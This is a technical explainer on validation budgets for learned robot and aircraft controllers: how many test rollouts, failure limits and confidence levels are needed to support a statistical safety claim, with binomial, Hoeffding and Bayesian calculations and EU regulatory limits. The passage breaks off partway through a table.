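# How many test runs a safety claim about a learned controller needs

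## What a validation budget for a learned controller is

A learned controller is a control policy produced by training rather than written by hand. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a machine senses into its next movement. It may land an aircraft, drive a car or move a robot arm. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the policy acts by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and training adjusts it to maximize a numerical reward. Other policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) found reinforcement learning in use in champion-level drone racing and in commercial four-legged robots.

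A validation budget is the total number of test runs available to support a claim about how often a learned controller fails. The basic unit is the rollout, one complete run of the controller, simulated or physical, which an evaluator scores as safe or failed. Some developers count the budget in hours or miles instead.

Validation budgets matter more for learned controllers than they did for older designs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) describes the change for robot hands. Classical grasping theory let researchers prove that a given grip holds, whereas the evidence for a learned policy is its score over many simulated attempts. Only 70 of the 113 published methods in the survey came with a trial count, and where researchers gave a count per condition, the most common was 10 trials.

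### Reward, success rate and failure probability

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum does not treat safety separately from other objectives. *RL-STPA* (2026) points out that the reward function implicitly defines every objective the policy has, so the policy receives no penalty for a hazard that the function's designer left out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles.

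Task success and safety can differ widely. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ran four controllers for a simulated walking robot through 10,000 rollouts each, and recorded task failures separately from breaches of a limit on accumulated safety cost. One controller failed at the task in 1.5% of rollouts but broke the safety limit in 99.8% of them. Another, whose training had penalised safety costs, failed at the task in 0.8% and never broke the limit.

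Writing safety into the reward helps, but it does not make a high reward evidence of safety. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The reward fully covers the safety condition, because the policy earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. The researchers ran a verifier that follows all the states a policy can reach on six policies with near-maximal average reward. It could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. This does not show that all six are unsafe, because the verifier overestimates the reachable states and sometimes runs out of memory, but the researchers also found actual failing runs for two of them. One of the two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, 1,000 test runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of showing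 even one failure.

König and colleagues conclude that safety-critical uses need a proof, and that no probabilistic guarantee is enough. The same figures can also be read more mildly, because whether those 12 states matter depends on the safety claim. A controller that fails from roughly one starting state in eight million would satisfy almost any failure rate a developer is likely to promise, provided the sampled states resemble those it will meet in use.

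Another reason to score safety separately is that a measure the policy was trained to maximize is a poor test of the result. The policy can learn to score well without gaining the property being measured. Abuelsamen cites a reward for imitating human hand motion that was highest when the robot hand never touched the object, because contact disturbed the motion the hand was supposed to copy.

The observed success rate, the share of rollouts that succeeded, is closer to what a safety claim needs, at least if "success" includes meeting the safety conditions. But it describes only the runs that took place. The claim is about the failure probability p, the chance that a rollout fails when its conditions come from the situations in which the controller will operate. We can't observe p directly, and a controller with a p of 5% can easily succeed in every run of a short series.

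### Fresh rollouts of a frozen policy

Validation begins when training has stopped and the policy no longer changes. Reinforcement learning can keep updating a policy from new experience, and an updated policy is a different controller with a different p. In the CartPole work, further training on the failures raised the average number of provably safe steps from about 64 to at least 93 and lowered the average reward from 496 to 423. Test results from before that training would not have applied to the retrained policy. Changes to the software around the policy also matter. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that changing the control rate, or how much past observation the policy receives, alters the system under evaluation.

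The rollouts also have to be new. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, count only runs that they generated after freezing the policy, because training runs may make the policy look better than it is. Training has already adjusted the policy to what happened in those runs. Runs that a developer used to pick the best of several candidates have a similar problem, since the winner probably owes part of its lead to luck.

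### The pass/fail model

Almost every calculation of a validation budget starts by treating rollouts as Bernoulli trials, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each rollout ends as either safe or failed. Its conditions are an independent draw from a single operating distribution, which is the stated mix of starting conditions, disturbances and surroundings to which the claim applies. The failure probability p is unknown but the same for every draw.

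Robotics researchers try to make their tests fit this description. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), an operator resets and randomises the scene before every physical rollout. GS and colleagues restart their simulator before each run and redraw the starting state and noise, so that nothing carries over from one run to the next. Runs linked by a shared set-up or continuous operation provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

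The failure probability p is defined for a particular operating distribution. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists what that distribution might cover for a robot arm: the objects, the tasks, the lighting, the table texture and the positions of things. A landing controller has different failure probabilities in light wind and in gusts, and rollouts in light wind don't measure the probability of failure in gusts, however many are run.

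Under the model, a controller with failure probability p completes n rollouts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Jiang and Yang compare 10 successes in 10 rollouts with 200 successes in 200. Both give a success rate of 100%, but the formula shows that the second result is stronger evidence that p is small.

| True failure probability | Chance of 10 successes in 10 | Chance of 200 successes in 200 |
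|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | less than 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | about 1 in 28,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 82% |

A controller that fails one run in twenty will pass ten tests in a row more often than not, but it will practically never pass 200 in a row. The longer series therefore excludes controllers that the shorter one lets through. However, a controller that fails once in a thousand runs would still pass all 200 tests about four times in five, so 200 passes hardly distinguish it from a perfect one.

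A confidence interval expresses the same thing as a range of success probabilities compatible with the results. For 10 successes in 10 runs, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.00. The same formula gives 0.98 to 1.00 for 200 successes in 200 runs. Ten runs leave a wider interval if some of them fail. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, puts the uncertainty from ten runs at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 runs per task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points. That advice is for comparing policies on a benchmark, and an uncertainty of 10 points is far too large to show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand.

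### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The failure limit, written p*, is the largest failure probability that the claim allows. The required reliability is 1 − p*, so a failure limit of 0.05 means a required reliability of 95%. The confidence level, written 1 − δ, is how often the test procedure avoids approving a controller that exceeds the failure limit. GS and colleagues set the failure limit at 0.05 and the confidence level at 90%. They use the limit to express how much risk the user will tolerate in operation, and the confidence level to deal with the uncertainty of having seen only a sample.

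The phrase "95% reliability at 95% confidence" uses the same figure for two different things. The first 95% is the minimum share of rollouts that the controller must complete safely in the long run. This is a modest requirement for many machines, since a fleet making 1,000 landings a day at exactly that rate would expect 50 unsafe ones daily. The second 95% limits how often the test approves a controller that falls short of the first. If a thousand teams each submitted a controller that fails slightly more often than one run in twenty, the test would approve no more than 50 of them on average. Raising the confidence level makes these mistaken approvals rarer without raising the reliability required of the controller.

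A 95% confidence level also does not mean that an approved controller has a 95% chance of being good enough. If every team submitted a bad controller, every approval would be wrong, whatever the confidence level. Calculating the probability that a particular controller is good enough requires a starting belief about it. Jiang and Yang's Bayesian method starts by treating all success probabilities as equally likely and revises that belief after each rollout.

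Approving a controller whose failure probability exceeds the limit is a false approval. Failing to approve one that meets the limit is a false rejection. The confidence level limits only the probability of false approval, so a procedure that never approved anything would have 100% confidence even though it would be useless.

The other two numbers share the word "horizon" in much of the literature. The validation horizon is the maximum number of rollouts, at which testing stops whatever the result. A developer may set it below the full budget. Some tests use a fixed number of rollouts, such as a zero-failure test, in which the evaluator approves the controller only if every rollout succeeds. In a sequential test, the evaluator may approve, reject or continue after each rollout or batch, and the validation horizon keeps the test from running indefinitely. To account for these repeated looks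 at the results, the evaluator can use an anytime-valid bound, a confidence bound that keeps its stated error rate however often anyone inspects the results.

Episode length, the duration of a single rollout in steps or seconds, affects p itself. All six CartPole policies passed the verifier's check over 10 steps, the length an earlier study had required, but none passed over 200. More 10-step rollouts would have given a more precise estimate of the failure probability over 10 steps, but would have missed the failures that came later. A failure limit of one in a thousand is therefore incomplete without an episode length.

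### Approval and certification

When the rollouts support the claim that p is no larger than p* at the stated confidence, the result is a statistical approval. It holds for one frozen policy, one operating distribution and one definition of failure. Some of the literature uses grander terms. For example, GS and colleagues call their statistical bounds "certificates", although no authority issued them.

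Legal certification requires more than a good score over some number of simulated landings. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), which governs civil aviation, an applicant for a certificate for an aircraft part must demonstrate that the design complies with its certification basis, the set of requirements laid down for it. Rollout results might form part of that demonstration. The regulation also provides for continuous checks that the requirements behind a certificate still hold after it is issued.

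In their study of landing controllers, Jiang and Yang allowed no decision before 30 rollouts and stopped at 100. They state that neither number is meant as a universal certification requirement. Both were used in an experiment with a 95% reliability target in a simplified simulator. For another controller or a stricter failure limit, the number of rollouts needed to support each claim has to be worked out again.

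## Stating the safety claim before choosing the number of rollouts

A safety claim precise enough to test might be: "Under the wind and visibility recorded at these airports, the aircraft leaves the runway or touches down outside the permitted zone in at most one landing in 1,000, at 95% confidence." This claim includes a failure event, a unit of exposure, an operating distribution, a failure limit and a confidence level. Changing any of them can alter the number of rollouts needed, so the developer has to settle them all before running the first one.

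### The failure event

If only a breach of a safety limit counts as failure, a controller that ends every run at once looks perfectly safe. GS and colleagues avoid this by scoring a rollout as failed when the controller misses its goal, or when its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget d:

F = 1 if the goal is missed or c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T > d; otherwise F = 0

Here cₜ is the penalty that the simulator charges for unsafe behaviour at step t.

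The definition of failure determined whether one simulated car controller met a 5% failure limit. In 10,000 rollouts, it missed the goal 1.64% of the time and exceeded the cost budget 3.00% of the time. The upper confidence bounds on these rates were 1.95% and 3.41%, so the controller would have passed if only one of these counted as failure. But only four rollouts failed in both ways, so counting either as a failure gave a combined rate of 4.60%, with an upper bound of 5.10%, which exceeded the limit.

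The definition of failure affects the number of rollouts needed as well as the verdict. By the same formula, if failures occur at the observed rates, about 200 rollouts would be enough to pass this controller when only missed goals count. Counting both kinds of failure would raise the number to about 15,500, because a rate of 4.6% is hard to distinguish from 5%.

Whether to combine harmless and harmful failures into one rate depends on who will use the claim. A buyer wants a controller that works, so a car that stops short of its destination counts as a failure. Someone concerned with injuries would probably want a separate, stricter limit on harmful failures, because the combined rate counts a harmless stop the same as a collision.

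The definition also includes the cost budget d. GS and colleagues recalculated their bounds for several budgets, using controllers trained with a penalty on safety costs. The figures below are upper bounds on the failure probability, averaged over nine settings of small disturbances to the sensors and actions.

| Simulated task | d = 25 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 80% | 38% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
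| Car | 46% | 22% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Point robot | 48% | 20% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

On average, the car controller misses a 5% limit with 100 rollouts and easily meets it with 250, even though its behaviour is the same. A developer who is allowed to choose the number of rollouts after seeing the results can therefore often determine whether the controller passes.

### Average cost and single episodes

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning limits the average cost of an episode instead of the chance that an episode goes over budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, argue that a limit on the average may fail to control rare, very costly episodes. It can also allow episodes to go over budget often. If the budget is 25 and the average cost is 20, almost four in five episodes could cost slightly more than 25, provided the rest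 cost nothing.

The point robot in the table, a real case, had an average cost of about 29, well under a budget of 50. Yet with that budget, nearly one in five rollouts failed, almost always by exceeding it.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports both measures for controllers trained to copy recorded runs. It calls a controller safe when its average cost is within budget, and by that standard the method succeeded on 12 of 15 simulated tasks. Pooling the episodes from all 15 tasks, the paper puts the chance that a single episode exceeded its budget at 22.4%. The pool includes the three tasks on which the average was also too high, so the figure for the other 12 is probably lower. Even so, "safe on 12 of 15 tasks" does not imply that over-budget episodes are rare.

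An average suits costs that add up harmlessly across runs, such as energy or wear. For collisions, the probability per episode is a better measure, but Haroon and Fleming point out that a pass/fail score treats a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as fully unsafe. It also treats that cost the same as a cost of 500. A developer who cares about severity can set two limits, a looser one for any breach and a stricter one for serious breaches, and each will need its own calculation.

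The event in the safety claim also has to concern the controller itself. Haroon and Fleming's statistical guarantee covers the recorded runs they select for training, and they state that it does not cover the resulting controller. In a comparison they ran, controllers trained only on recordings that stayed within budget still exceeded the average-cost limit on three of 20 tasks.

### The unit of exposure

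Rollouts give a failure rate per rollout, but people usually state risks per landing, per hour or per mile. How to convert between these units depends on what causes the risk.

Aviation rules use the average probability per flight hour. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, a page on a private technical site, defines this as the average probability of the failure on a flight divided by the average length of a flight. In its example, two systems on an aircraft that makes 10-hour flights each have a risk of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 10⁻⁸ per flight. The first system's risk grows with time in the air, while the second's is the same on every flight, regardless of length. On an aircraft that makes 2-hour flights, the first system's risk is still 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second's is still 10⁻⁸ per flight, but that is now 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

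The risk from a landing controller is mostly a risk per flight, because a flight normally ends in one landing, however long it is. A safety claim based on long flights therefore also applies to short ones if it is stated per landing, but not if it is stated per hour.

For road vehicles, the choice between a per-hour and a per-mile limit matters because the conversion depends on speed. A limit of one failure in 10 million hours is one in 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour, and one in 600 million miles at 60. The same per-hour limit therefore allows fewer failures per mile on a motorway than in a city.

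### From short rollouts to long missions

Suppose a warehouse robot works eight-hour shifts, and its developer tests it in 10-minute rollouts. If each 10-minute period carries a failure probability p, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one failure in m periods is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A shift contains 48 such periods. A limit of 1% per rollout therefore allows a failure probability of up to about 38% per shift. To hold the risk per shift to 1%, the developer would need a limit of about 1 in 4,800 per rollout.

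The risk per shift depends on whether failures in different periods are independent, though another assumption matters more. If each period carries a 1% risk and nothing is known about how failures in different periods are linked, the risk per shift can be anywhere from 1% to 48%. It is 1% if the same shifts fail in every period, and 48% if no shift fails more than once.

The more serious assumption is that the 48th period resembles the first. Every test rollout starts from a fresh reset, but by the seventh hour of a real shift the robot's motors may be hot and small errors in its estimated position may have accumulated. If such an error only becomes dangerous after three hours, 10-minute rollouts will miss it, just as 10-step rollouts would have missed the later failures in CartPole. A robot that fails in the first 10 minutes has also failed the shift, so short rollouts give a lower bound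 on the risk of a long mission, but not an upper bound. A developer can start some rollouts from conditions typical of later hours, but only if someone has recorded those conditions.

Some claims do allow a shorter test. Lu and Yi study costs that never stop accumulating but are discounted, so that a cost at step t counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ slightly below 1. If no step can cost more than 1, everything after step H adds at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the total. To keep that remainder below a chosen allowance α, it is enough to run for

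H = ln(1/((1 − γ)α)) / (1 − γ)

steps, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, H is 461. A rollout whose discounted cost is no more than d − 1 after 461 steps can't exceed d later, however long it continues. The developer pays for the shortcut with a slightly stricter budget.

This argument depends entirely on discounting. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 1,000 counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same cost at the start. Such discounting may be reasonable for money or electricity, and Lu and Yi try their method on an energy storage problem. It makes little sense for a crash, which is just as bad in the last minute as in the first. For crashes, the developer has to run full-length rollouts or defend the assumption that the risk per period stays constant.

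A cost budget also ties the claim to an episode length. GS and colleagues sum costs over the whole episode without discounting, so a budget of 100 would be about twice as strict in an episode twice as long.

### The operating distribution

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to describe an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work, including restrictions on weather, place and time of day. A failure probability also depends on how often each condition occurs, so a list of conditions is not enough to define one.

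The results of GS and colleagues show how much the frequencies can matter. Their point-robot controller failed in 2.87% of rollouts with clean sensors, but in 38.9% when the sensors had random error scaled to 5% of each reading's range. The overall failure probability is about 4.7% if one rollout in 20 has sensor errors of this size, and about 6.5% if one in 10 does. Both mixtures have the same design domain, but only the first meets a 5% limit.

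If nobody knows how often each condition occurs, the developer can make a separate claim for each one, as GS and colleagues do for each noise level. Separate claims are stronger because good results in common conditions can't offset bad results in a rare one, but each condition needs its own rollouts. Even a carefully weighted distribution describes only the conditions expected at the time, and the controller may face a different distribution at a new site or in a new season.

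### Where failure limits come from

The failure limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so statistics can't supply it. For aircraft systems, that judgement began with accident records. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, older official European guidance, puts the historical rate of serious accidents from operational and airframe causes at about one per million flight hours, and attributes about 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for serious accidents from all system failures together is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

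Engineers can't check that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft, so they divide it up in advance. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the usual method, which is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and to give each a hundredth of the total. This produces the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. The number 100 is a round assumption, so the limit is based as much on convention as on accident data.

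If a dangerous command from a learned landing controller counts as one of these conditions, the limit for an aircraft that makes 2-hour flights is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. The 5% limit that GS and colleagues use in their simulations is 25 million times looser. This doesn't make their limit wrong for simulated robots, but it shows that the usual limit in one field is a poor guide to what another field requires.

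The European rules for automated vehicles leave more to the manufacturer. Regulation 2022/1426 requires it to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

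*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 without changing that footnote. It added requirements for automated valet parking, including one that the vehicle avoid colliding with anything on, crossing or cutting into its path. No finite number of successful rollouts can show that the probability of a collision is zero, so this requirement gives no failure limit to test against. The approval authority instead sets pass and fail criteria for a list of test scenarios.

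Industrial machinery has a different scale. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, grades safety functions into four integrity levels. Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities per demand for functions that act only on rare demands, such as an emergency shutdown, and to a range of dangerous failures per hour for functions in continuous use. A developer who borrows one of these levels first has to decide whether the controller acts on rare demands or continuously.

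### Comparison with human performance

The Commission's regulation defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition doesn't give a single failure limit, because it leaves open which human drivers to compare against. Accident statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so they would set a lower standard than the "competently and carefully driven" vehicles that the regulation also mentions.

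The comparison also needs the same event, unit and operating distribution for the controller and its baseline. An automated shuttle on quiet suburban roads should do better than the average for all roads, because human drivers also do better there.

People who accept the comparison can still disagree about which event to count. In its comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for the minimum safety level to cover serious injuries as well as deaths. Counting injuries would also help validation, because they are more frequent than deaths and the same number of hours would give more information about their rate, though the limit would have to be higher to match.

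### Exposure

With p* = 0.001 and 10,000 landings a year, a controller exactly at the limit would fail 10 times a year on average. For an average of one failure in ten years, the operator needs a limit of 1 in 100,000. At that limit, the chance of at least one failure in the decade is still about 63%. An operator who wants that chance to be no more than 10% needs a limit close to 1 in a million.

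The same calculation shows why a limit chosen for a trial may not suit full deployment. The EU's small-series scheme allows up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. If 1,500 vehicles each operate for 3,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour means about one expected death every two years. For 100,000 such vehicles, the same rate means 30 expected deaths a year. The risk to each passenger is the same in both cases, but the public may not see it that way. A developer who expects the fleet to grow should therefore choose a limit that suits the larger fleet.

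### The confidence level

The confidence level depends on how harmful a false approval would be, and it can determine whether a controller close to the limit passes. GS and colleagues want their 90% confidence to hold for nine noise settings at once, so they divide the permitted 10% error among the nine, which raises the confidence for each setting to about 98.9%. At that level, the car controller with 460 failures in 10,000 rollouts had an upper bound of 5.10%, which exceeded the 5% limit, so it failed. At 90% confidence for that setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

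A certification procedure can meet its confidence level even if every certificate it issues is wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated their procedure 6,000 times on a task for which, in almost every case, no available selection of training runs met their limit on unsafe runs. The procedure issued 283 certificates, all of them wrong. It still met its confidence level, because it allowed false certificates in up to 10% of repetitions and issued them in less than 5%.

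If a team tests ten unsafe controllers at 90% confidence, using fresh rollouts for each, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%. The safety claim should therefore include the number of attempts that the confidence level covers, and a team that expects to submit several versions needs a higher confidence level for each one.

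## How many rollouts a given reliability level needs

Once the developer has set the failure limit and the confidence level, the shortest fixed-length test that can support the claim is usually a zero-failure test. Its length depends only on those two numbers. As Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) point out in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, the robot's complexity doesn't affect the number of rollouts, so a hand with 20 joints needs no more than a cart with one.

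### The zero-failure number

A controller whose failure probability is exactly p* completes n rollouts without a failure with probability (1 − p*)ⁿ, and a worse controller does so less often. The test therefore keeps the chance of a false approval to δ or less if

(1 − p*)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p*)

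For a failure limit of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 rollouts, all of them safe.

| Failure limit p* | Required reliability | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

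When p* is small, ln(1 − p*) is almost equal to −p*, so n ≈ ln(1/δ)/p*. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is very nearly 3, so a developer needs about 3/p* rollouts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which deals with ordinary software, uses the same approximation to put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability after n runs without a failure.

Raising the required reliability adds far more rollouts than raising the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence multiplies the number of rollouts by about 1.5, but a failure limit ten times stricter multiplies it by ten. With a 5% failure limit, even 99.9% confidence takes only 135 rollouts.

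This helps when one claim covers several conditions. GS and colleagues need 98.9% confidence for each of their nine noise settings. A zero-failure test at that level takes 88 rollouts per setting, compared with 45 at 90%.

A safety claim needs only an upper bound on p, so all of the permitted error can go on that side. Many published intervals are two-sided and split the error between both ends. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a two-sided 95% interval for the success rate that starts at 83.2%, whereas the one-sided 95% lower bound is 86.1%. A developer who used the two-sided convention for a 5% failure limit would run 72 rollouts when 59 are enough.

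### Allowing some failures

A developer can instead plan a longer test that tolerates up to c failures in n rollouts. The chance of a false approval stays at δ or less if a controller exactly at the limit would have c or fewer failures with probability no greater than δ:

Σ C(n, k) (p*)ᵏ (1 − p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ δ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n rollouts fail. With c = 0 this becomes the zero-failure formula.

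The same test is often described using the exact binomial bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is exactly δ. A controller passes if this bound is at most p*. According to Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, no other method can improve on the one-sided bound without adding randomness of its own.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a test needs 59 rollouts with no failures, 93 with at most one, 124 with at most two, or 153 with at most three. GS and colleagues publish a longer list for the same limit at 90% confidence. The last column of the table below adds the numbers for 95%.

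| Failures | Rollouts at 90% confidence | Failure rate in those rollouts | Rollouts at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% | 153 |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% | 208 |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% | 336 |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% | 577 |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% | 1,260 |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% | 2,353 |

GS and colleagues label their list with the walking-robot simulator, but the numbers apply to any controller with the same limit and confidence level. The observed failure rate has to be further below the limit in a short test than in a long one, because chance affects a short test's result more. It can be no higher than 1.9% in 105 rollouts, but can reach 4.4% in 2,275.

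The developer has to choose a row before testing begins. Planning 59 rollouts but continuing to 93 after one failure raises the chance of approving a controller whose failure rate is at the limit from just under 5% to about 7.5%. Extending a test therefore requires a stopping rule designed for repeated looks at the data.

Simpler formulas for the bound are risky when failures are rare. Most introductory textbooks use a margin of error that is a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of rollouts. If no rollout fails, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so even one safe rollout would imply that the controller never fails. GS and colleagues reject this formula for safety work for that reason.

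*Physical AI* recommends either the exact bound or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better near zero. The Wilson interval is fine for reporting results, but Vincent, Feldman and Schwager list it among the methods that don't guarantee their stated confidence. A controller would pass a one-sided 95% Wilson test of a 5% failure limit after 52 safe rollouts in a row. A controller that fails 5% of the time has a 6.9% chance of doing that, so the test's real confidence is about 93%.

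### Why Hoeffding's inequality asks for too many

Some researchers calculate bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any quantity with known upper and lower limits. If the values lie between a and b, the probability that the average of n independent values misses the true mean by ε or more in a given direction is at most

exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²)

For pass/fail results b − a is 1. If no rollout fails, the bound reaches p* when

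n = ln(1/δ) / (2p*²)

With a failure limit of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this comes to about 15,000 rollouts, compared with 299 from the exact calculation. For a limit of 0.001 it is about 1.5 million instead of 2,995.

Hoeffding's inequality is valid here but requires more rollouts than necessary, because it uses only the range of the outcomes. It has to hold even when outcomes vary as much as that range permits, as they do when half of all rollouts fail. Outcomes vary much less when only 1% fail, and the exact method accounts for this. Near a failure rate of one half, Hoeffding's inequality would require only about twice as many rollouts as the exact method.

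Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for averages of quantities that aren't pass/fail. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) study neural controllers whose proposed movements go through a safety filter, which substitutes a backup plan when a proposal is unsuitable. They use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average share of proposals that the filter lets through. The exact binomial method doesn't apply because it needs a count of failures, and this share can take many values between 0 and 1 in each episode.

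Even for averages, the bound is of little use to a developer when the possible range is wide. GS and colleagues apply it to the reward of their point robot. The average reward over 10,000 rollouts was 21.7, and the lower bound on the true average was −278. This gap of about 300 implies they allowed for a range of about 20,000 between the lowest and highest possible reward. Reducing the gap to 10 would take 900 times as many rollouts, or nine million.

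### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about p, called the prior, and updates it using the rollout results. The prior is usually uniform, meaning that all values of p are equally likely. With this prior, after k failures in n rollouts, the updated belief, or posterior, is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. *Memory Without Curation* reports its robot results this way, but in terms of successes instead of failures.

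The developer approves the controller if the posterior probability that p is no higher than p* reaches the chosen level, such as 95%. With no failures, that probability is

1 − (1 − p*)ⁿ⁺¹

Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 5% reaches 95% after 58 rollouts with no failures, or 92 rollouts with one failure. These Bayesian numbers are always one less than the exact binomial numbers, so the choice of method barely affects how many rollouts are needed.

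Unlike the confidence level, the posterior gives a probability for one particular controller, but that probability is only as accurate as the prior. Jiang and Yang tested a landing controller that succeeded in about 95.7% of its landings, yet the posterior probability that it met a 95% requirement was only 57%.

A uniform prior on the failure probability p gives a 50% chance that the controller fails more than half the time, and only a 0.1% chance that p is below 0.001. Most developers would consider that too pessimistic for a controller that has already done well in training.

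Other priors can change the number considerably. These are the numbers of safe rollouts, with no failures, that bring the posterior probability of meeting a 5% limit to 95%:

| Prior belief about the controller | Safe rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 58 |
| Uniform, plus one earlier success and one earlier failure | 90 |
| Uniform, plus 30 earlier successes | 28 |
| Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to very good and very bad controllers | 38 |

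A developer who treats a good record with an earlier version as 30 successes can therefore halve the number of test rollouts. Counting the record this way is hard to justify if retraining has since changed the controller. Someone who has to accept the result, such as a customer or a regulator, should at least see the number of rollouts needed under a uniform prior too. With thousands of rollouts and dozens of failures, the choice between these priors would matter much less.

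*Memory Without Curation* also pools the outcomes from all the tasks in a benchmark, which it can do because each task has the same number of rollouts. A pooled result supports a claim about the average over tasks but not about each task. If a robot does ten tasks equally often, never fails at nine of them and fails half the time at the tenth, its overall failure probability is 5%.

### The chance of rejecting a good controller

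None of these numbers ensures that a good controller passes. That can take many more rollouts.

Suppose the failure limit is 1% and a controller's true failure rate is 0.5%. The zero-failure test needs 299 rollouts, and the controller has a probability of 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, of completing them all without a failure. A developer who plans only 299 rollouts will therefore probably see the controller fail the test even though it meets the limit.

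The same problem arises at other limits. When p* is small, a controller with failure probability p passes a zero-failure test with probability of about δ^(p/p*). At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a controller that fails half as often as the limit allows passes about 22% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often passes about 74% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a controller must fail about one-thirteenth as often as the limit allows. Zero-failure tests therefore suit controllers that fail far less often than the limit allows, and developers who can't run longer tests.

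For any planned test, the chance of approval is

A(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

A(p) is the same sum as before, with the controller's true failure probability in place of the limit. The developer looks for the smallest n, with a matching c, that keeps A(p*) at or below δ and raises A(p) to the desired chance of approval. For the controller that fails 0.5% of the time, an 80% chance of passing the 1% limit takes about 1,940 rollouts, more than six times the zero-failure number, with up to 12 failures allowed.

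*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers the same situation, in which the developer expects the true failure probability to be about half the limit. Its formula sets n from the desired margin of error alone, without accounting for the chance of approval. The controller passes if the observed rate is below the limit by at least that margin. If the margin is half the limit, the formula gives about 770 rollouts for a 1% limit at a two-sided 95% confidence level. But the observed rate then has to be at most 0.5%, which is the rate the developer expects, so the controller would pass only about half the time.

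### Controllers close to the limit

The number of rollouts needed rises steeply as the true failure probability approaches the limit. The table below is for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. Its second column gives the chance of passing the 59-rollout zero-failure test, and the last two columns describe the shortest test that gives at least an 80% chance of approval.

| True failure probability | Chance of passing with 59 rollouts | Rollouts for an 80% chance | Failures allowed |
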